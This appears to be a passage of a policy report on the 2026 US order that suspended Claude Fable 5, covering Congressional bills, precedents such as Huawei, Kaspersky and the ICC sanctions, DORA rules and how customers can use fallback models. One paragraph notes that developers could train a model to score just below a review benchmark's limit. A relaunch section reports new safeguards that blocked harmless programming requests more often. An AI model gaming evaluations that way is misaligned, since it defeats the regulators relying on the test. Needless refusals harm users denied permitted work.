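| President's directive | Federal agencies | Six months for agencies like the Pentagon; none for others in practice | Blocked |
| Hegseth's announcement | All military contractors, for any purpose | None | Blocked |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | None | Blocked |
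| FASCSA designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in work under covered contracts | Effective at once; 180 days to clear the Pentagon's own systems | In force; rehearing requested |

### Bills in Congress

The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in July that they could keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. The proposals differ in who would judge a model and what they would look for.

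The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of some AI systems before deployment. It mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would not have addressed officials' concerns about Fable 5. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to addressing those concerns. Under this bill, the Energy Department would test the largest models and could ask for their code, training data and weights. Developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill sets no time limit for the tests and no special appeal procedure.

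A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. Pillsbury, apparently describing the same draft, says it has support from both parties and would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### How a deadline and a published standard would help customers

Suppose the German insurer wants to move its claims assistant to a new model and needs 20 days to test it. The developer submits the model to the government on 1 September. If the law gives officials 30 days and treats silence as approval, the insurer will know by 1 October whether it can use the model. It can book its testers for October and switch by the 21st. Without a deadline, it has to keep the testers waiting or risk having none when the model arrives. It also can't safely agree a date to stop using the old model.

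With a deadline, the insurer knows when to expect an answer, and a published standard helps it predict that answer. If officials published the level of cyber ability that requires review, the insurer could ask the developer how the new model scored, or choose a smaller model below that level. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention customers.

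If developers knew exactly what the benchmark measured, they could train a model to score just below the limit. Publishing the limit and the procedure but keeping the test questions secret would avoid much of this problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to find the risks, and officials facing a deadline might refuse a model simply because they had run out of time. Allowing a single extension, with written reasons, would ease these problems.

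Time to adjust is just as useful after a purchase ban. If a contractor has 180 days to remove Claude and needs 60 to replace it, it can wait until day 120 to start. Both courts had made their first rulings by day 34, counting from the Pentagon's memo of 5 March, so the contractor could have read them before spending anything on a replacement. The civilian agencies that lost Claude on 27 February could not wait for the rulings.

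Contractors could have guessed that Anthropic might lose its own Pentagon contract after Hegseth ordered on 9 January that the Pentagon's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". They had much less reason to expect that Anthropic's refusal of that term would restrict which AI model they could use themselves. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a contractor choosing an AI supplier has to consider which future Pentagon terms that supplier might refuse.

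## How other industries handle an ordered withdrawal

Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. Governments have usually given people much longer to stop using other technology they depended on. The United States allowed phone networks to keep maintaining their Huawei equipment for 15 months, and users of Kaspersky's antivirus software had about 100 days before their updates stopped. British operators have until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, more than seven years after ministers announced the decision. Two disputes over Microsoft's cloud services are closer to the Fable 5 case, because the users depended on servers that someone else controlled.

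### Huawei equipment in phone networks

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, according to White & Case's *US Designates Huawei to Entity List, Issues Temporary General License*. The listing affected Huawei's customers as well as its suppliers, because phone companies send the manufacturer technical data when they need a fault fixed.

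Four days later BIS issued a temporary general licence, which anyone who met its terms could use without applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies that had signed a contract by 16 May maintain networks that were already fully operational, including with software updates and patches. It also covered support for existing phones. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) said this would give operators "time to make other arrangements". Lerude pointed out that American companies that sold components to Huawei got little relief. Someone who had bought a Huawei phone in 2018 therefore kept getting Google's updates, while models launched after the cut-off came without Google's apps.

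The first licence lasted 90 days. BIS extended its *Temporary General License* to 18 November 2019, then renewed it four more times before letting it lapse on 13 August 2020. Operators had 451 days in total, but they could never count on more than about three months at a time, which is enough to install a patch but far too little to plan the replacement of a rural network. Many small American operators were still running Huawei equipment years later, partly because Congress had at first provided well under half the money they needed to replace it. When the licence lapsed, BIS kept a narrower permission, with no end date, for security research needed to keep existing networks reliable.

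In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that December and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. It acted because the United States had just tightened its controls on Huawei's chips. Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that Huawei would have to use substitute parts and that the agency could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's future products. Days before the decision, BT and Vodafone had warned MPs that removing the equipment by 2023 would cause blackouts for their customers.

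Legally binding orders followed in October 2022, with earlier deadlines for the riskiest places than for ordinary masts. Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 2023 and from the core of their networks, which handles all the traffic, by the end of that year.

### Kaspersky's two dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (June 2024) banned Kaspersky's American business on the grounds that the Russian government could force the company to exploit its software's deep access to customers' computers.

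Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans from 20 July (Holland & Knight, 2024). On 29 September it had to stop sending updates and running the online service that gives its software information about new threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the later date would give users time to find alternatives, and that people who kept using the software would face no penalty.

Antivirus software recognises threats partly from descriptions that its maker keeps updating, so its protection weakens each day after the updates stop. The September cutoff for updates removed much of the product's value without making anyone delete it. Until then, Commerce accepted the danger it had just described, even though Russia could have used a malicious update to reach users' computers. It evidently thought that suddenly leaving so many people without protection would be worse.

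Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky moved its American customers to UltraAV, a product from another company. Some Windows users found that their antivirus program had uninstalled itself and installed an unfamiliar one. They had no gap in protection, but they hadn't chosen the new supplier. A company that hosts AI models could make a similar switch on its own servers by sending a customer's requests to a different model, and the customer might not notice until the answers changed.

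### Nayara Energy loses two suppliers

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, holds 49%. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft, an American company, cut off its services to Nayara on 22 July, according to sources cited by Business Recorder, and staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams.

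Nayara accused Microsoft of acting abruptly on its own interpretation of the sanctions, and of blocking Nayara's access to its own data even though Nayara had paid for its licences in full. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which called on Microsoft to respond on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later.

Accounts differ on how the case ended. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reports that Nayara credited the court's "prompt intervention" and said the judge had disposed of the petition in its favour. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara dropped the petition after its services were restored. Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was in discussions with the EU "towards service continuity", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft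 restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The sanctions were still in force, and it is unclear what had changed Microsoft's view of them.

Nayara uses accounting software from the German company SAP, whose Indian subsidiary stopped supplying support, patches and licence keys on 24 July. Nayara had taken Microsoft to court within a week, but it did not write to demand these SAP services back until 29 August, probably because the accounting software was already installed and kept working. Then India changed its sales tax on 22 September. *Indo-Russian Oil Refiner Nayara Seeks to Restore SAP Software Services*, in Outlook Business, reports that Nayara said it could no longer issue invoices because SAP had blocked the module it needed for the new rules. SAP replied that it had not yet released a patch for those rules to anyone.

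Nayara argued that EU sanctions could not govern a contract between two Indian companies for services in India. SAP said that its German parent provided the support, that EU law requires European companies to do their best to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions, and that its staff could face criminal charges in Germany. The contract also freed SAP from liability if export law forced it to suspend support. In *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, the judge, Bansal (2025), refused to order SAP to restore the support before it had filed its reply. The case was still pending in March 2026, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

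### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Khan later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (report circulated by Nexa, 2025).

Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its president, Brad Smith, also denied ending services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. These statements don't establish who disconnected Khan, since Microsoft could have closed his account and kept serving everyone else.

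Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, telling British MPs that ending Khan's access was the court's decision (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament's IT department, which can switch MPs' accounts on and off. One MP replied that Khan had been doing his job and had lost his account because of an American sanction, and that "this could happen to us".

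According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the ICC and asked for a correction, though it still maintains that the court decided on users' access. The apology makes Milward's version less reliable but does not show that Microsoft acted alone.

The court's other staff kept their accounts, regardless of who closed this one. A business customer's administrator knows who each user is, but in June 2026 Anthropic did not. If Commerce had let business customers remove the users its order covered, many American companies could have kept using Fable 5, although this would not have helped with accounts held by the general public.

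The ICC decided to stop relying on Microsoft. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) discussed the departure in October 2025, and the court has since switched to openDesk, a German office suite. A year later, when Anderson interviewed the scholar Benjamin Thorne about the change for *The US administration may see the ICC as an institutional pilot* (2026), the court was still working to reduce its dependence on American technology.

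### Sanctions licences

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. American companies now need permission from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) to deal with the court. The same day, OFAC issued four general licences that let some dealings continue, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The broadest, which runs for 180 days until 7 April 2027, covers the court's operations and the winding down of contracts. The others concern IT and cloud services, pensions and certain detainees.

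Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the IT licence shows that the US government may leave email running even when it sanctions an organisation in an allied country. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* quotes the licence as covering services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", such as email, web hosting and video calls. An AI model that summarises witness statements fits that wording less well than a video call, so a provider would probably ask OFAC before relying on the licence.

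Other wind-down periods are much shorter. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave companies 30 days to end their dealings with people sanctioned in August under the same ICC programme. In October OFAC allowed 15 days for an Iraqi bank, according to Mondaq's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). Licence No. 12 permits only what is ordinarily necessary for winding down, and any payment to a sanctioned person must go into a frozen account. On similar terms, a cloud company might be able to return a customer's files but not answer the customer's new questions. The Huawei licence was broader because it permitted ordinary maintenance.

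OFAC also exempts some essential goods. Its *General License No. 6* lets people supply individuals sanctioned over the ICC with food, medicine and medical devices, and with software updates for those devices. The exemption depends on the product, so suppliers don't have to judge how important the individual is.

Licences protect continuity only if suppliers are willing to use them, and many prefer to avoid anyone on a sanctions list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the ICC, lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands. In August 2026 the State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web-hosting collective, as a terrorist group. Italy had not done so, but the collective lost its account at an Italian bank, its PayPal account and its web address. It announced within days that it was closing.

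### Rules that make banks and insurers prepare

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. A firm needs an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers, and it must test the plan and review it periodically. For the German insurer, paying claims would almost certainly count as an important function. An assistant that summarises claims files might therefore need an exit plan, depending on how well the claims handlers could manage without it.

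DORA also requires firms to assess concentration risk before they sign a contract, including how easily they could replace the supplier and how much they already depend on it or on companies closely connected to it. Suppose the insurer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud and chooses a second American developer's model, also through Amazon, as its fallback. If Amazon's service failed, the insurer would lose both models. It could avoid this by moving the fallback to Microsoft's cloud, but it would still lose both if a US order covered both developers.

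Contracts for important services must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the customer moves elsewhere. This is useful in a dispute over price, but it may be useless after a government order, because a contract cannot authorise a supplier to break the law. SAP's contract with Nayara expressly allowed SAP to suspend support after such an order.

European supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service if the supplier does not deal with serious risks. The supervisors must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans.

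European supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, using firms' registers of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and data-centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on the list.

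Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can demand information from these companies and make rules for them, but only about their most important services to the financial sector. The companies must prepare for the termination of such a service for any reason, including by helping customers move to another supplier and recover their data.

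Here too, all four are cloud companies. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that MPs welcomed the July designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

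The omission matters because regulators could not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026 by asking Amazon to prepare for power cuts or broken servers. Designating Anthropic would not have stopped the US order either, but it could have given British regulators a reason to ask in advance how the company would move banks to another model, and how quickly.

### What would work for a hosted model

The withdrawals differ most in how long existing users had and in what they could keep.

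| Case | Time before existing users lost service or support | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, US licences | 15 months, about three months or less at a time | Existing networks and phones, with updates |
| Huawei, UK 5G | Nearly seven and a half years for most equipment | Existing equipment until its removal date |
| Kaspersky | About 100 days | Use of the installed program, without updates |
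| ICC | 180 days for most dealings | Email, web hosting and video calls under a separate licence |
| Nayara and Microsoft | None, according to Nayara | No email or Teams until Microsoft restored them |
| Nayara and SAP | None | The installed software, without support |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hours | Anthropic's other models |

Replacing a hosted model within a notice period is easier than replacing phone network equipment, because it doesn't require work on masts. An insurer that needs 20 days to test a new model could manage comfortably with 90 days, the period in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. One firm date would serve the insurer better than repeated extensions like those BIS granted for Huawei, which rewarded operators for waiting to see whether BIS would renew again.

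A provider could also withdraw a model in stages, closing it to new customers on day 1, stopping existing customers from building new applications on it on day 30 and switching it off on day 90. Or it could follow Britain's approach of starting with the riskiest places, withdrawing the model first from tasks such as searching for software weaknesses and last from claims summaries. This requires safeguards that can tell such tasks apart, which Fable 5's classifiers could not do perfectly.

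Kaspersky's customers had its software on their own computers, as Nayara did with SAP's. Commerce let people keep using Kaspersky's software, but the same leniency would not help users of a hosted model unless the provider also had permission to keep serving them. The Huawei licence also allowed security patches to existing networks, whereas the June order shut out some of the engineers who might have repaired the models' safeguards. A wind-down licence for a model should therefore cover the staff who maintain it.

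Exemptions for essential users depend on whether the provider can identify those users. Anthropic could identify the organisations approved to use Mythos 5, but a developer may not know about a hospital that uses its model through a software company and a cloud reseller. Governments could let such customers send proof of their exemption to the developer through their suppliers, or exempt a type of use, as OFAC does with medical devices. Grid operators deciding whom to disconnect have an easier task because they know where each large customer is.

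Appeals have to be fast, or come before the shutdown. Kaspersky could respond before Commerce made its final decision. Nayara got its email back two days after the court first acted, but almost six months after Nayara sued, the court still had not decided its request about SAP. For a hosted model, the most useful protection would be a short period in which the provider can ask a judge to suspend the order while the service is still running. The June order gave Anthropic no such period.

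A wind-down period makes sense only if the government can tolerate some further use. Officials feared what Huawei and Kaspersky might do one day, and they could accept that risk for a few months while customers changed suppliers. When the danger comes from the users, advance notice can make things worse. If a foreign intelligence agency were using a model to find ways into hospital computers, a 90-day wind-down would let it continue for those 90 days and give it a reason to work faster.

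Aviation regulators face a similar problem when an aircraft has a dangerous fault, because every flight repeats the risk. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash, and airlines had to use other aircraft or cancel flights. An AI service can keep running after an immediate stop only if a replacement is ready. The government can narrow the stop by letting organisations it has already checked keep the model. Commerce took two weeks to make this exemption for Mythos 5 and, earlier, four days to make one for Huawei's existing customers. It could have drafted both exemptions before it sent the orders.

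## What happens to running services when access ends

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, applications that depend on it either show their users an error or send their requests to another model. Both happened on the evening of 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. Few customers lost anything important, because the model was three days old and most companies were still trying it out.

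### The first hours

An application's requests usually specify a model by name. Once the provider disables that name, every request fails, and retrying doesn't help as it might during an ordinary fault.

Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50pm Washington time, about three and a half hours after Commerce's letter arrived, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon followed at 9:26pm, when it was already Saturday morning in Tokyo. It told customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

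Netlify, which hosts websites and passes their requests on to AI models, first warned customers that requests to Fable 5 were failing 11 hours after the letter. It marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The model stayed offline for another two weeks, so measuring the shutdown from Netlify's notice would give a length of only two days.

GitHub (2026) told users that Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, lost Fable 5 the same evening but kept its other Claude models. Programmers could pick another model from the menu, but software that runs unattended needs a fallback model that its engineers have set up beforehand. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the content platform Cosmic, says the company automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Cosmic is advertising its own product, and its account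 doesn't show that the agents worked equally well after the switch. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that a writer for the technology site had a development project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it.

### What changes when another model takes over

Suppose the German insurer's claims assistant ran on Fable 5, and its engineers now have to move it to another model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that customers of Vercel's gateway, which gives developers access to many companies' models, can switch models by changing one line of code. The insurer's engineers would still have to check everything that depends on how the old model behaved.

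**Settings and refusals.** When Fable 5's safeguards block a request on Bedrock, Amazon returns the code for a successful request and marks the refusal in a separate field, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, so an application has to check that field to detect a refusal. If the replacement model reports refusals differently, the insurer's program might file an empty summary without anyone noticing. Fable 5 also fixes some settings that other models let developers choose, such as how much the wording varies between answers.

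Fable 5 accepts images. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released that same week, accepts only text (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). GLM-5.2 could summarise a claimant's letters but could not interpret the photographs of the damaged car.

AWS says Fable 5 can work by itself on tasks lasting several days. If the model becomes unavailable on the second day, the application may still have a record of the work, but the next model has to process that record from the beginning because it can't use the intermediate results stored for the old one. This costs relatively little. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's prices as $1.40 per million tokens for new input and $0.26 for stored input, so a history of 500,000 tokens would cost 70 cents instead of 13. Amazon now offers a credit that removes much of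 this extra cost when a customer retries a refused request on another Claude model, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

Half-finished actions are a bigger problem. If the old model had sent a letter to a claimant but not yet recorded it, its replacement might send a second one. The insurer can prevent this by having its own software log each action as it happens, so that any model has a record of what has already been done.

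**Quality and safety checks.** If the insurer had started its 20 days of tests on 12 June, it would have finished on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 came back. Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to decide task by task whether a substitute is acceptable, and to pause work that can't tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or different use of tools. Some tasks would go back to people, such as the insurer's claims handlers, who would read the files themselves until the tests were complete.

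Getting the old model back also takes work. Copilot users regained Fable 5 on 1 July (GitHub, 2026), but its new safeguards blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, Claude subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then had to buy credits. On Bedrock, the Japanese IT company Classmethod had found the model in Virginia and Stockholm on 10 June. On 1 July it found the model in Ireland, Tokyo and two more American regions, but not in Stockholm, and one of the two ways of connecting returned "not found" errors, according to its article *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*. A company that switched back automatically could have had a second interruption.

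Providers give much more notice when they retire models themselves. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. That gave the insurer enough time for its 20 days of tests. AWS's documentation puts Fable 5's end of life no earlier than 9 June 2027, after a "legacy period" of at least six months, whereas the order removed the model three days after launch.

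### Where the displaced requests go

In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 through Vercel's gateway, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). If all those requests had moved to Opus 4.8, its load would have risen by 22%. A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and peaks at 800 would then peak at 976, just within its capacity. Anthropic could also switch the chips that had been running Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

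Opus 4.8 started returning more errors that evening, 73 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, according to IsDown (2026). The timing alone is weak evidence that a rush of displaced users caused them, because the same list shows errors on Opus 4.8 on 8 June, before Fable 5 launched, and at least one fault in Anthropic's services on each of the five days before the order.

Switching to another supplier is harder, because the chips that served the old model stay with the old supplier. Suppose three suppliers handle 40, 30 and 30 requests a second, each at 80% of capacity. A government then orders the largest to stop serving all its models. The other two can each handle 37.5 requests a second, so together they could take on 15 of the 40 displaced requests, and the other 25 would fail. The remaining suppliers would probably protect their existing customers first, so a company that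 had never bought from them could wait longest.

In June, the order left Anthropic's other models running and did not affect its competitors, so it did not test whether this would happen.

### How little depended on Fable 5

Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that most large companies had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products. GitHub was also still introducing the model to Copilot gradually, and its business customers could use it only after an administrator turned it on. Those customers also had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the answers for up to 30 days, which other Claude models in Copilot did not require.

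In its first month back on sale, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, attributes the low share to Fable 5 costing about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An order against Opus 4.8 would have been far more disruptive, because the model received more than four times as many requests on Vercel's gateway and companies had had more time to build on it.

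### Availability and shared causes

The export controls lasted 18 days, or 432 hours. For a service that needed Fable 5 and had no fallback, the highest possible availability that year was

$$1 - \frac{432}{8{,}760} \approx 95.1\%$$

Counting until the model returned on 1 July lowers the figure slightly to 94.8%. The same service could have reached 99.98% if it had switched to a tested fallback within two hours.

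Ordinary faults disrupt services far less than a government order ending access does. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with Fable 5 for about four and a half hours, but on average only 1.4% of requests failed, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). With steady traffic, that equals a complete outage of less than four minutes. An uptime record made up of such faults is little help in predicting how long a government order might last.

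A second supplier reduces the time a service is down if the two suppliers' outages are independent. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 5% of the time, which is about the same as one 18-day shutdown a year. Both would then be down at once for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year.

The calculation changes if some outages hit both suppliers at once. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to estimate it is

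$$P(\text{both down}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2$$

where *q* is the share of time each supplier is unavailable and *β* is the fraction of that time due to causes they share. The first term is the time when a shared cause stops both. The second is the time when separate problems happen to overlap. If half of the outage time has a shared cause, the result is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + (0.5 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.025 + 0.000625 \approx 2.6\%$$

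That is ten times the figure for independent suppliers, and almost all of it comes from the first term.

| Share of outage time with a common cause | Both suppliers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 22 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 62 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 224 |
| All | 5% | 438 |

Adding a third supplier that shares the same cause would reduce the 2.6% only to 2.5%, while finding a second supplier that doesn't share it would reduce the 2.6% to 0.25%.

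A company that uses one American developer's model as a fallback for another's could lose access to both, because the same officials can restrict both developers under the same laws. The reported request to delay GPT-5.6 came while Fable 5 was still offline. But the request did not affect OpenAI's existing models, so a company with GPT-5.5 as its fallback would have had a working model throughout.

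One order is not enough to estimate *β*, and its value depends on why a government acts. A quarrel with one company affects only that company's customers. If officials decided that every model above some level of hacking ability was too dangerous, they could restrict several developers on the same day. American developers also share some cloud companies and electricity grids, so a cloud or power failure could interrupt several of their services at once.

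Models from a single supplier have even more in common and can fail together. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, errors affected several other Claude models across Anthropic's apps and its developer service, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Customers who had switched to Opus 4.8 may have lost access to that too. On 30 July, Fable 5 and the newer Opus 5 failed at the same time for users of the code editor Cursor, according to Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026).

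The formula also leaves out how long each outage lasts. A service that is unavailable 5% of the time could be down for 72 minutes every day or for 18 days in a row once a year. The insurer could work around a short daily outage, but an 18-day outage would leave it with a backlog of claims.

### Anthropic's market share and GLM-5.2

Some commentators concluded that the order had driven developers to a Chinese competitor. The main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* added up the tokens sent to each company's models there in June.

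| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% |
| 9 to 15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% |
| 16 to 22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| 23 to 29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% |

Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while that of GLM, Z.ai's family of models, rose from zero to 6.7%. According to the analysis, GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

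Both starting points exaggerate the change. The 20.7% is from the week Fable 5 launched. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 percentage points, not 3.1, and its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because OpenRouter was growing so fast. DeepSeek lost 6.8 points over the same period, although no order applied to it. GLM's starting figure of zero seems to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which was handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or between 1% and 2% of all traffic.

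Several dates in the analysis are also wrong. The order came on 12 June, but the analysis dates the ban to 15 June, one day before it dates GLM-5.2's release. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its coding plan subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison, and SemiAnalysis gives the same date for the weights. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, not on 3 July as the analysis states.

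With the dates corrected, the analysis's own daily figures suggest that the launch of Z.ai's new model caused the rise in GLM's traffic. On the three days after the order, GLM's traffic on OpenRouter was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual 63 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, the day of the launch. If developers had been switching from Anthropic to GLM, some of that growth should have come earlier.

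GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper than Fable 5. It cost $4.40 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). New models at such prices can gain users quickly even when no government has restricted a rival. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, when Fable 5 was back on sale, and traffic to Kimi models on Vercel's gateway more than quadrupled within the month.

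The order may still have helped GLM-5.2. Z.ai tried to benefit from it. Gordon reports that the company contrasted its published weights with "frontier models" that "can suddenly become unavailable". But OpenRouter's totals don't distinguish the effect of that appeal from the effects of the model being new and cheap.

OpenRouter's usage also doesn't represent the wider market well. Chinese open models account for more than half of it, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July.

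Among the ordinary American businesses in Ramp's data, the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and reached 43.5% in July. About 5.8% of businesses that buy AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models, but 93% of those also paid Anthropic, so most were adding a supplier rather than replacing one. Ramp counts a company as a customer however little it spends, so it could miss a company that halved its use of Claude.

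Spending data suggest a temporary dip. The Financial Times' *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026). Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on payments with Slash's own cards, reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July.

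The best evidence on individual customers comes from Vercel's gateway, but it doesn't show how many of Fable 5's original users returned. After the model came back, its daily volume there returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Most of the original teams may have left, or they may have been outnumbered by new ones. If 100 teams had tried it in June and 1,000 used it in July, the original teams could all have returned and made up only a tenth of the total. Vercel could settle the question by publishing how many of the June teams returned, and how that compares with other expensive models after their first week.

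### What companies can do in advance

The main remedies protect against different problems, so a company may need more than one.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback from the same supplier | Repeating tests whenever either model changes | Help if the whole supplier fails |
| Second supplier | A second contract, more testing and separate security checks | Help if an order covers both suppliers |
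| Self-hosted open-weight model | Servers and staff, even when idle | Match the best closed models |
| Reserved compute | Paying for capacity whether or not it is used | Keep a forbidden model running |
| Contract terms | Negotiation, and perhaps a higher price | Override a government order |

**A tested fallback** is usually the cheapest place to start, because a hosted model costs little until it is used. The company first has to know where it depends on a particular model. Forrester recommends listing every process that calls a model by name, and asking software suppliers which models their products use and what the suppliers would do without them. The insurer may depend on Claude through fraud-detection software even if it has no contract with Anthropic.

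Fallbacks also go out of date. If the insurer had chosen Opus 4.6 through Copilot as its fallback in June, it would have needed another fallback by 1 September. Gartner warns against relying on whatever substitute the supplier chooses, since the supplier doesn't know which of the insurer's tasks are risky. A sensible test is to send a small part of real work through the fallback every week, so that engineers discover a changed setting before they need the model urgently.

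Switching to a second supplier is easier for companies that already use several. The busiest applications on Vercel's gateway use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Losing one model is inconvenient for companies like these, but a bank that has approved a single model for a single purpose has much more to do to replace it.

Forrester says it is wrong to abandon American models for European or Chinese ones, because those are subject to their own governments and export controls, but it suggests foreign suppliers as backups. Its objection is a good argument against replacing one supplier with another but a weaker one against keeping both, since the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to issue orders in the same month.

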